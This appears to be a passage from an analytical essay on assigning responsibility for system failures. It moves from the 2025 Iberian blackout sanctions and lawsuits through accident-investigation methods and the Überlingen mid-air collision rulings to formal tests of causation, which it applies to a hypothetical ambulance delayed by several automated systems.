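The protection relays are the hardest to judge. The panel found that many settings either departed from the requirements or met them but didn't suit the grid's needs. Red Eléctrica considers at least nine disconnections incorrect because voltage on the transmission grid was still within its limits when those plants disconnected. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the early trips. Both can be true, because measurements can show that a plant disconnected too early without showing which device disconnected it or why.

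Ownership complicates matters further, because many renewable plants reach the grid through a substation or line that they share with other producers or that another company owns. One badly set relay there can disconnect several plants whose own equipment is working properly. The panel found that the voltage controls on some of these local networks didn't fit the needs of the wider system. In its March 2026 recommendations, the CNMC (2026) also noted that connections shared by several producers are complex.

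The clearest example of a badly set rule is the voltage limit. Portugal allowed its largest lines to reach 420 kV, while Spain allowed 435 kV on occasion. But Spanish generators could disconnect at 435 or 440 kV, as Bayern Innovativ explains. The rules could therefore allow plants to disconnect at a voltage that was also permitted on the grid. At best, the margin between the two limits was 5 kV, or little more than 1%.

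The regulator, the CNMC, does not accept that the rules were inadequate. Cani Fernández, then its president, told a parliamentary committee in April 2026 that P.O. 7.4 was binding, that everyone concerned knew it, and that the tools available on the day were sufficient to manage the system (Congreso de los Diputados, 2026). There is some support for this. Red Eléctrica says that panel members from outside the company ran simulations in which the blackout did not happen if certain conventional plants absorbed more reactive power. That is strong evidence that the amount those plants absorbed mattered, but it doesn't quite prove that obeying the rule would have been enough, because the simulated plants may have absorbed more than the rule required.

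Fernández also gave a timeline for replacing the rule. The CNMC asked Red Eléctrica for a proposal in June 2020. After it arrived in 2021, generating companies said they lacked the capabilities it required, so the CNMC approved a pilot project in 2022. Red Eléctrica sent a new version in March 2024. The CNMC planned to approve it in April or May 2025 and did so in June, after the blackout. Fernández denied that the proposal had been left to sit idle. Five years may be a reasonable time for such a change, but the CNMC, which is now judging the companies, helped decide which rules they were under.

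### About a hundred cases

The panel stated that it did not mean to allocate liability or responsibility to anyone, which is usual for technical investigators, and left that to the national authorities. pv magazine wrote that the report "distributes responsibility" among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulatory environment, but the panel had only traced causes to them.

In Spain, the CNMC announced its first cases on 17 April 2026, against Red Eléctrica and 19 power plants (Ara, *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout*, 2026). A week later it opened 35 more, 19 of them against the energy company Iberdrola (Diari Catalunya, *CNMC expands investigations into 2025 blackout with 35 new sanctions*). In May it turned to renewables, with a case against the energy trader Mercuria over the lines that connect large solar parks near Seville (Renovables Verdes).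 By June more than 100 cases were public (Irigoyen, *Spanish energy company Repsol sues Iberdrola, Naturgy and Endesa for 120 million*, 2026). That total comes from the press, since the CNMC's announcement in late April gave no figure.

When there were 56 cases, only three were for "very serious" infringements. One was against Red Eléctrica, one against the operator of the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants, and one against the operator of the Cofrentes plant, according to Diari Catalunya's *Nuclear Power Plants Under Scrutiny After Blackout and CNMC Investigations*. There were still only three in December, according to El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026).

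In its notice of 24 April, the CNMC said that the blackout had many causes and that the cases did not in themselves attribute it to the companies concerned. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days, which investigators found while examining 28 April. El Español nevertheless ran a headline saying that the CNMC saw Red Eléctrica as responsible for the blackout.

The cases are also still undecided. The CNMC's energy directorate investigates, the companies reply and may offer evidence, and then either the CNMC's council or the energy ministry decides. A case can take nine to eighteen months, depending on how serious the alleged infringement is.

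### Breaking a rule and causing the collapse

Whether a company broke a rule is a separate question from whether it helped cause a blackout. The renewable plants on a fixed power factor helped cause the one on 28 April without any evident breach. A plant that ignored its voltage target on some other day may deserve a fine, but that breach did not contribute to the blackout.

Foro Nuclear, the nuclear industry's association, uses this distinction in its defence. It says that the cases against nuclear plant owners are unrelated to the blackout and have nothing to do with safety. That may be correct, and the CNMC's warning allows for that possibility. But if a company broke the rules that applied to its plants, it can still be fined even if the breach did not cause the blackout.

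A conventional plant that missed its target on the morning of 28 April is in a more difficult position, because it may have both broken a rule and contributed to the collapse. To show that the breach contributed, an investigator would have to work out how much reactive power the plant should have absorbed and what the voltage would then have been. The simulations that Red Eléctrica cites changed the behaviour of several units together, so each owner can argue that making up its own shortfall would not have prevented the collapse.

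Red Eléctrica has maintained since the panel's report came out that it "did not fail". It argues that the law requires it to operate the grid so that it can survive any single failure, a standard engineers call N-1, and that the nine incorrect disconnections amounted to at least N-9. It also notes that the panel did not list the company's choice of which plants to run that day among the causes, and that every analysis had shown the grid meeting its safety criteria. On the first anniversary of the blackout, Red Eléctrica drew attention to a single plant, which it said people in the industry had been discussing as the origin within hours of the collapse.

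This is a reasonable defence against a charge of fault, but Red Eléctrica's summary of the causes leaves out the reactors. The panel's list of causes includes their manual operation and the fact that staff had not reconnected them. The company may have followed every rule and still contributed to the collapse. Even if nothing obliged it to automate the reactors earlier, whether it should have done so is a separate question.

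In the sanctions case, Red Eléctrica asked the CNMC in May 2026 to drop the charge. It complained that the CNMC had described the alleged facts so vaguely that the company had to prove its innocence, and that the case file left out more than fifty reports and documents it had supplied. It also alleged that the CNMC had a conflict of interest, which it called public knowledge but did not explain in its press release. One obvious possibility is the CNMC's role in writing the voltage rules. If companies caused the collapse by breaking adequate rules, they are at fault, but if the rules were inadequate, some of the fault may lie with whoever approved them. This does not show that the CNMC is biased, but a court or a separate body would be better placed to decide whether the rules were adequate.

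In October 2026, Red Eléctrica received a reprimand in a CNMC report, which covered how the company and others restored the supply rather than what caused the collapse (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). After a total blackout, a grid has to restart from a few power plants that can start without outside electricity, and staff then reconnect the rest area by area. The CNMC inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. It called the recovery "swift and effective" but found that nobody had tested the whole procedure and that some of the stations in the plan were unavailable when they were needed. Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026) adds that some of the plans were out of date.

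Responsibility for a particular injury depends on the restoration of power as well as the collapse. Someone whose medical equipment ran out of battery at ten in the evening was harmed by both the collapse at 12:33 and whatever kept the power off for the next nine and a half hours. The people who could have restored power sooner are partly different from those who could have prevented the collapse.

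### Who has paid so far

Electricity customers were among the first to pay, although nobody suspects them of having caused the blackout. In August 2026 the CNMC set the cost of restoring the supply at €38.7 million, to be recovered through electricity bills, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026). Consumer associations objected, but the CNMC replied that it had no power to charge the cost to the state budget instead.

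Red Eléctrica has lost some income too. Economía Digital's *La CNMC castiga a Red Eléctrica por disparar el uso de gas* (2026) reported that in November the CNMC cut 84% from the incentive payment the company could earn for its performance in 2025. The CNMC cited forecasting errors and a sharp increase in the use of gas plants to stabilise the grid. The cut therefore partly penalised spending on stability, and was not a penalty for the blackout.

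The fines have been slower and may be small. When Fernández's term ended in June, Economía Digital's *El relevo de Cani Fernández en la CNMC deja en el aire* (2026) put the fines at stake at €558 million. Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026) reported that by the start of December the CNMC had worked out its first proposed fines, all for minor infringements, which carry a maximum fine of €600,000 each. El Español reported that the CNMC might also downgrade some cases from serious to minor, as it had with the company Huéneja. If a hundred cases all ended as minor infringements, the fines would total at most €60 million.

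The first proposals are a poor guide to the rest, though, because the simplest cases tend to finish first. *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (Qué!, 2026) reports that in October the CNMC expected to close about fifty cases by March 2027 and to leave Red Eléctrica's until last. People who suffered losses would receive none of the money from the fines and have to bring their own claims.

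The oil company Repsol has brought one of the largest claims over the blackout. Its refineries went into emergency mode when the power failed, which damaged equipment and cut production. After failing to reach a settlement, Repsol went to court in October 2026 and claimed €120 million from three electricity companies, Irigoyen reports. Naturgy supplied Repsol's refinery in Galicia, Iberdrola the one near Bilbao, and Endesa those in Tarragona and Puertollano. Repsol also named Red Eléctrica as jointly liable, which could make Red Eléctrica pay for losses that others helped to cause.

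Repsol chose its defendants based on its contracts. Endesa faces a claim for the damage in Tarragona because it sold electricity to the refinery there, whether or not an Endesa plant did anything to raise the voltage. Depending on the terms of those contracts, Repsol may be able to win without proving who caused the blackout. In an earlier dispute, a court ordered Iberdrola to pay €17.88 million to Petronor, Repsol's subsidiary near Bilbao, which suggests that such claims can succeed. Irigoyen mentions no supply contract between Repsol and Red Eléctrica, so the claim against Red Eléctrica probably depends much more on what it did wrong and what effect that had.

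Ara lists Repsol's installations among those in the CNMC's first round of cases. If a case involving Repsol concerns conduct that contributed to the collapse, the defendants could argue that Repsol should bear part of its own loss.

Insurers, who had paid for some of their customers' losses, could not wait for the CNMC to resolve this. Many took legal action before the first anniversary of the blackout so that their right to claim would not expire. The CNMC had opened its first cases only eleven days before that date, and people in the industry told Irigoyen that the litigation could take more than two years.

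## How do accident investigators explain a failure that no single part caused?

Air accident investigators, like the panel that studied the Iberian blackout, explain what happened without assigning liability. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, sets the rules for these investigations. Their sole objective is to prevent accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", according to the clause reproduced in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022). Courts and regulators can still pursue blame, but only in separate proceedings, according to the *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation.

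One reason for the separation is that investigators depend on witnesses. Pilots, controllers and engineers know things that no recorder captures, and they are more likely to talk if their answers won't be used against them. The other reason is that people looking for someone to blame tend to stop once they find a person who broke a rule. An investigator who wants to prevent the next accident has to ask why breaking the rule seemed sensible, and why nothing else stopped the accident.

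### Keeping the reports out of court

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) ends an investigation by stating the accident's "probable cause". Section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code prohibits anyone from using any part of a board report, including this statement, in a civil action for damages over the accident.

Companies sometimes rely on the rule, though it doesn't always help them. After an airliner crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, the plaintiffs wanted to show the jury the NTSB's report. The engine maker, General Electric, and the airline, United, asked the court to exclude it (*In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1991).

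Lawyers disagree about how much of an NTSB report is barred from court. CSH Law's *What information from an NTSB report is admissible evidence in court* says a court will admit at most the factual portions, and never the board's opinion on the cause. But in a case described in Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, a judge struck a report even though the side using it argued that it relied only on the facts. The NTSB's regulations distinguish the board's report from its investigators' separate factual reports, which parties may use in court.

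An investigation can still be one-sided even if its report is excluded from court. AOPA's *The impact of NTSB reports in civil litigation*, written by a lawyer for a pilots' association, complains that the NTSB routinely asks manufacturers for input, while pilots and their families rarely see the evidence until the investigation is over. The Iberian panel had a similar weakness because it included members from the grid company and its regulator.

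### What counts as a cause

Accident investigators must decide what counts as a cause even when they aren't assigning blame. Four approaches have shaped how they decide, and each extends the search further beyond the broken part.

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied Three Mile Island and then argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident in any system with two properties. The first is that its parts interact in ways that operators can't predict or easily observe. The second, which he called tight coupling, is that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal, even if they are rare, because they result from the design of the whole system. The remedy is then to build in more slack or, in the worst cases, not to build the system at all. The Iberian grid fits Perrow's description well,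 since its power plants tripped in succession within seconds. But he offered no reliable way to measure either property, so his theory is easier to apply after an accident than before one.

The psychologist James Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes made on the day, while others are what Reason called latent conditions, such as understaffing, which managers may have created years earlier. Suppose there are four defences and each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four fail together one time in 10,000. But if a single maintenance job disables three of them, the chance of all four failing is one in ten while the job lasts.

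In a 1997 paper, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued that defences wear away because people under pressure to save money and effort keep adjusting how they work. Each person sees only their own part, and together they drift towards the limit of what is safe. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open. Rasmussen's AcciMap is a chart that arranges decisions by level, from government at the top to equipment at the bottom, with arrows showing which decisions made others possible. The causes on it may include a budget or regulation from years before the accident.

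Nancy Leveson, an American engineer, treats safety as a control problem. In her model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller can be a person, a company, a regulator or a piece of software. It gives commands, receives feedback and acts on a "process model", its picture of what it controls. An accident happens when the controllers together fail to enforce a safety limit, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, even if no component breaks. A command can be dangerous because it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force too long or too briefly.

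| Approach | What counts as a cause | What an investigator would ask about the ambulance |
|---|---|---|
| Perrow | Tight coupling and interactions nobody could foresee | Why could a power cut delay an ambulance within minutes? |
| Reason | Every hole in the defences, including old ones | What should have kept the route open, and why did each safeguard fail? |
| AcciMap | Decisions at every level that made the accident possible | Who approved the size of the fleet and paid for the dispatch system? |
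| STAMP | Inadequate control of a hazard | Who was keeping the total delay below 15 minutes? |

### Investigating the ambulance case

Leveson's method for investigating accidents with STAMP is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). The ambulance case from the beginning shows how its five steps work. The patient died after the grid controller delayed the ambulance by 6 minutes, the robotaxis by 9 and the dispatch system by 8. Each system met its specification.

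1. The investigator gathers the facts and identifies the limit that safety required. Here, the automatic systems must not delay an ambulance by 15 minutes or more between them. Each system on its own stayed within that limit, but the total was 23 minutes, and none of the three specifications mentioned a total.

2. The investigator draws a chart of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The grid operator gets readings from its power lines, the fleet operator from its cars and the dispatch service from its ambulances. Nothing connects the three. The dispatch system receives no message when traffic signals go dark or cars stop in the road. Different authorities oversee the operators, and nobody oversees their combined effect.

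3. For each controller, the investigator asks why its action made sense given the information it had. The grid controller had data on current and voltage but none on ambulances. The car software treated stopping as the safe option, which may be true for a passenger but not for a patient in an ambulance behind. The dispatch system had travel times from before the earthquake. The investigator then asks the same question about people. A manager may have bought a dispatch system without live road data because the service's targets covered only ordinary days.

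4. The investigator looks for flaws that run across the whole structure. For example, the three operators may never have held a joint exercise, or the fleet may have grown from 50 cars to 1,000 since the city last planned its emergency routes.

5. The investigator recommends changes and says who should make them. The city could put batteries in traffic signals along ambulance routes, and the operators could send the dispatch system live reports of dark signals and stopped cars. The government could also give one authority the job of keeping the total delay below the limit.

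An investigator using CAST identifies a missing limit, information that nobody was sending and a job that nobody had, all of which people can fix before the next earthquake. An investigator looking only for a broken part would have stopped after checking the three systems against their specifications and missed these problems.

But the missing limit is much easier to notice once the patient has died. Beforehand, engineers would have faced too many possible combinations of systems to write a rule for each. CAST also doesn't determine who should have set the limit, since it is hard to accuse an authority of neglecting a job that nobody had given it, and it doesn't measure how much each system contributed.

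### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers, many of them children, and nine crew. A Boeing cargo plane with two pilots was crossing its path at the same height over southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was controlling both aircraft from Zurich.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and then tells them how to avoid it. The units on the two aircraft communicate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". TCAS works independently of controllers on the ground and is meant to prevent a collision when other safeguards have failed.

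BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the work of Germany's federal air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minutes, given here in universal time.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | An alarm warns a controller in Karlsruhe of the conflict, but he can't reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
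| 21:34:56 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and both start to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide, and all 71 people on board die |

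The Tupolev's copilot, who had no official role on that flight, pointed out the TCAS command to climb. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down.

Either safety system alone could have prevented the collision. BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, although late, would have worked if TCAS had not told the Boeing's crew to descend too. TCAS would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. In Leveson's terms, the Tupolev had two controllers, and neither received feedback from the other. TCAS didn't transmit its instructions to the ground, so the air traffic controller in Zurich could not know that he was contradicting it.

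He was also working alone. His colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights, so he was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies and radar scales. A delayed Airbus was occupying him. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode for planned maintenance, and nobody had told him that this removed a visual warning, which would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. They had also switched off the main telephone system, and the backup had a fault. Three other colleagues were in the room for the maintenance, one of them to support him, but he didn't know what their jobs were. The maintenance illustrates a danger in Reason's model, that one job can open holes in several defences at once.

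The rules were also unclear about whether pilots should follow TCAS or air traffic control. ICAO's procedures left room for pilots to use their own judgement when TCAS gave an instruction. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, and the Tupolev's flight manual gave controllers the highest priority in avoiding collisions.

BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew kept descending despite a TCAS instruction to climb. It also named systemic causes, among them that the rules on TCAS were contradictory and that Skyguide's management had for years tolerated having only one controller working at night. Ten of BFU's 19 recommendations went to the Swiss aviation authority, and six went to ICAO. BFU wanted pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller ordered otherwise, and TCAS to transmit its instructions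 to the ground. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that Skyguide accepted the criticism of its training and safety management.

Much of what investigators learned about the control room came from the controller, who gave four interviews and answered every question. His cooperation supports the argument for keeping investigation apart from blame, but the separation did not protect him from a relative of some of the victims, who killed him in February 2004, three months before the report came out.

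### What the courts decided

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 a court in Bülach convicted four of them and acquitted the other four, as Starrantino and Finocchiaro recount in *The Überlingen Case* (2012). Three managers received suspended one-year sentences, and a fourth employee received a suspended fine. The judges found that those convicted had a chance to correct known safety problems but did not.

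The families of 30 victims sued Honeywell and ACSS, the American makers of the TCAS units. A federal judge in New Jersey declined to hear the case because it had little connection with the state, so the families sued in Barcelona. In 2010 the trial court there held that the pilot's guide was defective because it didn't make clear that TCAS took priority over a controller's instructions. It put 60% of the responsibility on air traffic control, 20% on the crew and 20% on the makers. In 2012 the appeal court held the makers solely responsible. Total damages rose from about $10.5 million to $66.5 million.

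Much of the appeal court's reasoning concerned what TCAS should have done when the Tupolev's crew did not follow its instruction. The system can reverse its instructions, instructing the descending aircraft to climb instead. It does this only if at least nine seconds have passed since the first instruction, at least four remain before the predicted collision, and the aircraft are already more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. The designers set these conditions to avoid frequent reversals, which would make pilots trust the system less.

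BFU found no malfunction and said the conditions for a reversal were not met. The appeal court decided that the conditions were met and that the TCAS units had failed to act on them. BFU and the court could disagree because the recorded TCAS heights changed in steps of 128 feet, more than the difference in dispute, and BFU could not estimate the error in some of the Tupolev's figures.

The case ended in Spain's supreme court with *Sentencia 649/2014* (Tribunal Supremo, 2015). The judges could not reweigh all the evidence, so they let the finding about the missed reversal stand. But they rejected the idea that the failure of a last line of defence cancels everyone else's responsibility. Zurich and the makers were each supposed to prevent the collision, and either could have prevented it by doing its job properly, so the court treated them as equally responsible.

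| | Air traffic control | The Tupolev's crew | The makers of TCAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFU, 2004 | Late instruction and poor staffing among the causes | Descending against TCAS among the causes | No malfunction, but an unclear guide |
| First Barcelona court, 2010 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Appeal court, 2012 | None | None | 100% |
| Tribunal Supremo, 2015 | 50% | None | 50% |

The court applied the equal split only to ACSS, halving what it owed, because the law of Arizona, where ACSS is based, allowed a reduction for Skyguide's share. Honeywell got no reduction because New Jersey law, as the parties had proved it, allowed one only if Skyguide was also a defendant. For parents who had lost one child and had not settled with either company, the award fell from $3 million to $2.25 million.

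The makers argued that TCAS created no danger and at worst had failed to be useful. The Tribunal Supremo answered that when a safety product such as an airbag fails to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent, the failure can count as a defect. A similar argument might apply to a robotaxi's emergency software.

### Why the answers differed

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "cause", which readers can easily take to imply blame even when investigators say it doesn't. BFU included the Tupolev crew's descent among the causes because the collision would not have happened without it. BFU was working under a law that excluded blame, but the Spanish judges read this finding as an accusation of negligence and rejected it. They adopted the reasoning of the Swiss judges, who thought the crew had good grounds to trust the controller. He had mentioned traffic ahead to their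 right, when the Boeing was to their left, so they could have concluded that he was steering them away from a third aircraft that TCAS wasn't showing.

Courts can also judge only the parties to a case. The supreme court cleared the makers of any design defect because American rules obliged them to build the version that the US aviation regulator had approved. Engineers had been studying a change to the reversal rule since 2000, but the regulator did not approve an improved version until April 2009. The judges didn't decide whether approval had taken too long, since no regulator was a defendant. BFU, by contrast, could send recommendations to anyone.

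Investigators' methods also influence their conclusions. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel (2009) compared what eight accident investigation manuals assumed about how accidents happen. All eight treated accidents as chains of causes that could branch and combine, and directed investigators mainly towards people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that investigators find the kinds of causes they look for, and that the causes they find determine what gets fixed. An investigator whose manual doesn't cover interactions between two organisations is unlikely to report one. But the researchers didn't study investigators at work, and an experienced investigator may notice things that the manual leaves out.

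Paul Salmon, Miranda Cornelissen and Margaret Trotter (2012) compared AcciMap, STAMP and a third method on the same accident, in which six students and their teacher drowned in a New Zealand gorge. The methods produced substantially different results. With only one accident and a few analysts, it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from the methods and how much from the analysts.

*Final Report*, a second analysis of Überlingen published by the University of Glasgow's computing department, used charts of events and causal factors to examine the controllers' dealings with the crews and neighbouring centres. It went beyond the scope of the BFU's investigation and found minor inconsistencies in the English version of the BFU's report.

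Investigators using any competent method would find the same basic facts, such as that the Zurich controller was alone and that TCAS and the controller gave opposite orders. The method has more effect on how far back they look and which contributing conditions they emphasise. Those differences matter a great deal to anyone who later uses the report to argue about responsibility.

### Just culture

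If a whole system caused an accident, each person in it can blame somebody else's decision. James Reason himself worried that investigators had gone too far in their search for distant organisational causes. Tight budgets and vague rules exist in nearly every organisation, including those that have no accidents, so finding them after a disaster is weak evidence that they caused it.

The aviation industry's approach, called "just culture", is to judge people by their conduct and not by how badly things turned out. Under a 2014 European Union regulation, employers should not punish aviation staff for honest mistakes that fit their training and experience, but this protection doesn't cover gross negligence or deliberate violations. One way to draw the line, called the substitution test, is to ask whether another competent person in the same situation would probably have done the same. If so,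 punishing the individual achieves little, because a replacement would make the same mistake.

The substitution test seems to conflict with Thompson, who rejects an official's excuse that somebody else would have done the same, but the test does not have to excuse everybody. If any competent person would have made the mistake, the next question is who created the situation and whether they could have changed it. The managers who created it must then pass the same test.

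At Zurich, the test largely clears the controller who went to rest, because he was following normal practice and nobody had explained what the maintenance would involve. Skyguide's managers are harder to excuse. In May 2001 two aircraft had come too close while the same controller was on duty, also without a colleague to back him up. The company debriefed him for 30 minutes and added a scale bar to the radar screens, but it kept leaving one controller on duty at night. The system-level explanation pointed to particular people in this case, and the Swiss court convicted some of them.

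It is less clear how just culture should apply to autonomous systems. Just culture protects employees who might otherwise hide mistakes for fear of losing their jobs, a reason that doesn't apply to a robotaxi. The company operating the robotaxi does have a reason to hide information, as Waymo's reluctance to release data on its stalled cars suggests, but a regulator can often require a company to hand over its records. Shielding the company from liability in return for openness would therefore give up much more than shielding its staff, for less benefit. A regulator could protect an engineer who reports that the cars may all send requests for help at once, and still penalise the company if it ignores the warning.

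## Which system caused the harm, when no single one was enough?

CAST does not determine how much each system contributed to the patient's death. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have developed tests for which events were causes, and some of these tests also quantify each cause's contribution. They all concern causal responsibility, so a system can count as a cause under every test even if nobody did anything wrong.

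In the ambulance case, the grid controller caused a 6-minute delay, the robotaxi fleet a 9-minute delay, and the dispatch system an 8-minute delay. The patient dies if the total delay reaches 15 minutes. No single delay is that long, so whether the patient dies depends on which delays combine.

| Delays that occur | Total | Patient |
|---|---|---|
| Grid and dispatch | 14 minutes | Lives |
| Grid and fleet | 15 minutes | Dies |
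| Fleet and dispatch | 17 minutes | Dies |
| All three | 23 minutes | Dies |

### The but-for test

Under the but-for test, something is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, calls this perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law, the law of civil claims for harm. Here the test counts only the fleet's delay as a cause, because without it the ambulance would have been 14 minutes late and the patient would have lived. Without the grid's delay the ambulance would have been 17 minutes late, and without the dispatch system's delay it would have been 15 minutes late. In both cases the patient would still have died.

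The grid operator and the dispatch operator can each say that the patient would have died even without its own delay. Each is right, but only because of the other's delay. If neither delay had occurred, the ambulance would still have been 9 minutes late, but the patient would have lived.

Sometimes nothing passes the test, even though the harm plainly had causes. If lightning and an arsonist's match both set fire to a dry forest, and either alone would have burned it down, removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire.

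### The NESS test

NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré supplied the basic idea in 1959, and the American legal scholar Richard Wright developed it from the 1980s on. Something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm but would not have been sufficient without it.

All three systems pass the test. The grid and the fleet together delayed the ambulance by 15 minutes, but the fleet alone would have delayed it by only 9, so the grid was necessary for that set to be sufficient. The dispatch system was likewise necessary to its set with the fleet, and the fleet was necessary to both sets. The excuse "the patient would have died anyway" fails here because a system can pass even if another sufficient set existed.

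"Sufficient" is hard to define. Halpern discusses one of Wright's own examples, in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoned tea and a person who drinks it look sufficient for a death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answered that the poison counts only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern replies that adding this condition doesn't make the set of conditions any more sufficient, since Pamela dies either way. He also asks where the list of conditions should stop, since it might have to include that she had no immunity and that nobody gave her an antidote.

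Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, answers much of this by writing the causal laws as equations. An event is a direct cause if, together with some other actual facts, it guarantees the outcome whatever else happens, and those other facts alone do not. An indirect cause must be connected to the outcome by a chain of direct causes. In Pamela's case, the chain breaks because the poison never took effect, so Claire's act is not a cause of the death.

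### Halpern and Pearl's definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept the but-for test but allowed it to be applied under changed circumstances. The lightning made no difference to the forest fire because the arsonist also dropped a match, but it would have made a difference without the match.

Their definition starts with a causal model, a list of variables and equations showing how each depends on the others. For the ambulance, let G, F and D stand for the delays from the grid, the fleet and dispatch. Each is 1 if the delay occurs and 0 if it does not. The patient's death is the outcome, with one equation:

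Death = 1 if 6G + 9F + 8D ≥ 15, and 0 otherwise.

The earthquake can't count as a cause because the modeller takes it as given, as part of the background. If the modeller added it as a variable, it would count as a cause, because there would have been no delays without it, but an earthquake can't be held liable.

Halpern and Pearl published the definition in 2001 and tightened it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample that Pearl and a co-author had published in 2003. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, then produced a simpler version. In a model M with background u, the fact that X has the value x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if three conditions hold:

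1. X did have the value x, and φ did happen.
2. There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, such that φ would not have happened if X had taken some other value x′ while W stayed at w. In symbols, (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, where the arrows mean "set to" and ¬ means "not".
3. X contains nothing superfluous. (X may be several variables at once, and this condition stops "dropping a match and sneezing" from being a cause of the fire.)

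The versions differ in their second condition. Halpern's 2015 version keeps W at its actual values. The 2001 version lets W take other values, as long as φ would still have happened with X at its actual value, even if any of the remaining variables were also reset to their actual values. The 2005 version also requires that φ still happen with only some of the changes to W.

A standard example shows why it helps to hold facts fixed. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later, so Suzy's throw fails the but-for test. Under the 2015 definition, we can hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock did not hit. The bottle would then survive if Suzy didn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle still breaks without it, whichever facts we hold fixed. The method works only if the model has a variable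 for whose rock hit the bottle. Similarly, if a stalled robotaxi stops an ambulance one street before a fallen tree would have, an investigator needs a record of which obstacle the ambulance reached.

In the ambulance case, the fleet passes the but-for test, so it is a cause under all three versions. The grid is also a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, because it makes the difference between 9 and 15 minutes if we suppose that dispatch caused no delay. Dispatch is a cause under those versions for the same reason, with the two systems' roles swapped. Under the 2015 version, neither the grid nor dispatch is a cause alone, because that version doesn't let us suppose that the other caused no delay. The two together are a cause, so each is "part of a cause".

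### Degrees of responsibility and blame

These definitions give only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for anything that isn't a cause and otherwise

1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on this one. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six has a degree of 1.

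The patient's death already depends on the fleet, so k is 0 and the fleet's degree of responsibility is 1. The death would depend on the grid after one change, removing dispatch's delay, so k is 1 and the grid's degree is 1/2. Dispatch's degree is also 1/2. The three degrees add up to 2, so they can't be used directly as shares of a bill.

The degree also ignores the size of each contribution. Chockler and Halpern imagine one person leaving 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another leaving 100, when the porch can bear only 999. They put both degrees at 1/2, but their formula gives 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. They suggest giving each variable a weight and dividing it by the total weight of that variable and any others that must change. With minutes as weights, the grid scores 6/(6 + 8), or about 0.43, and dispatch scores 8/(8 + 6), or about 0.57. The fleet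 stays at 1. Both people in the porch example also still score 1, whatever their weights, because nothing else has to change.

Psychologists have found some support for the formula. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says it matches, at least qualitatively, how people allocate responsibility. Halpern cites later experiments suggesting that people also consider how many ways there are to reach a situation in which one event would be decisive. Matching ordinary judgement is a weak reason to use the formula after a disaster, when people tend to blame whoever was closest to the failure.

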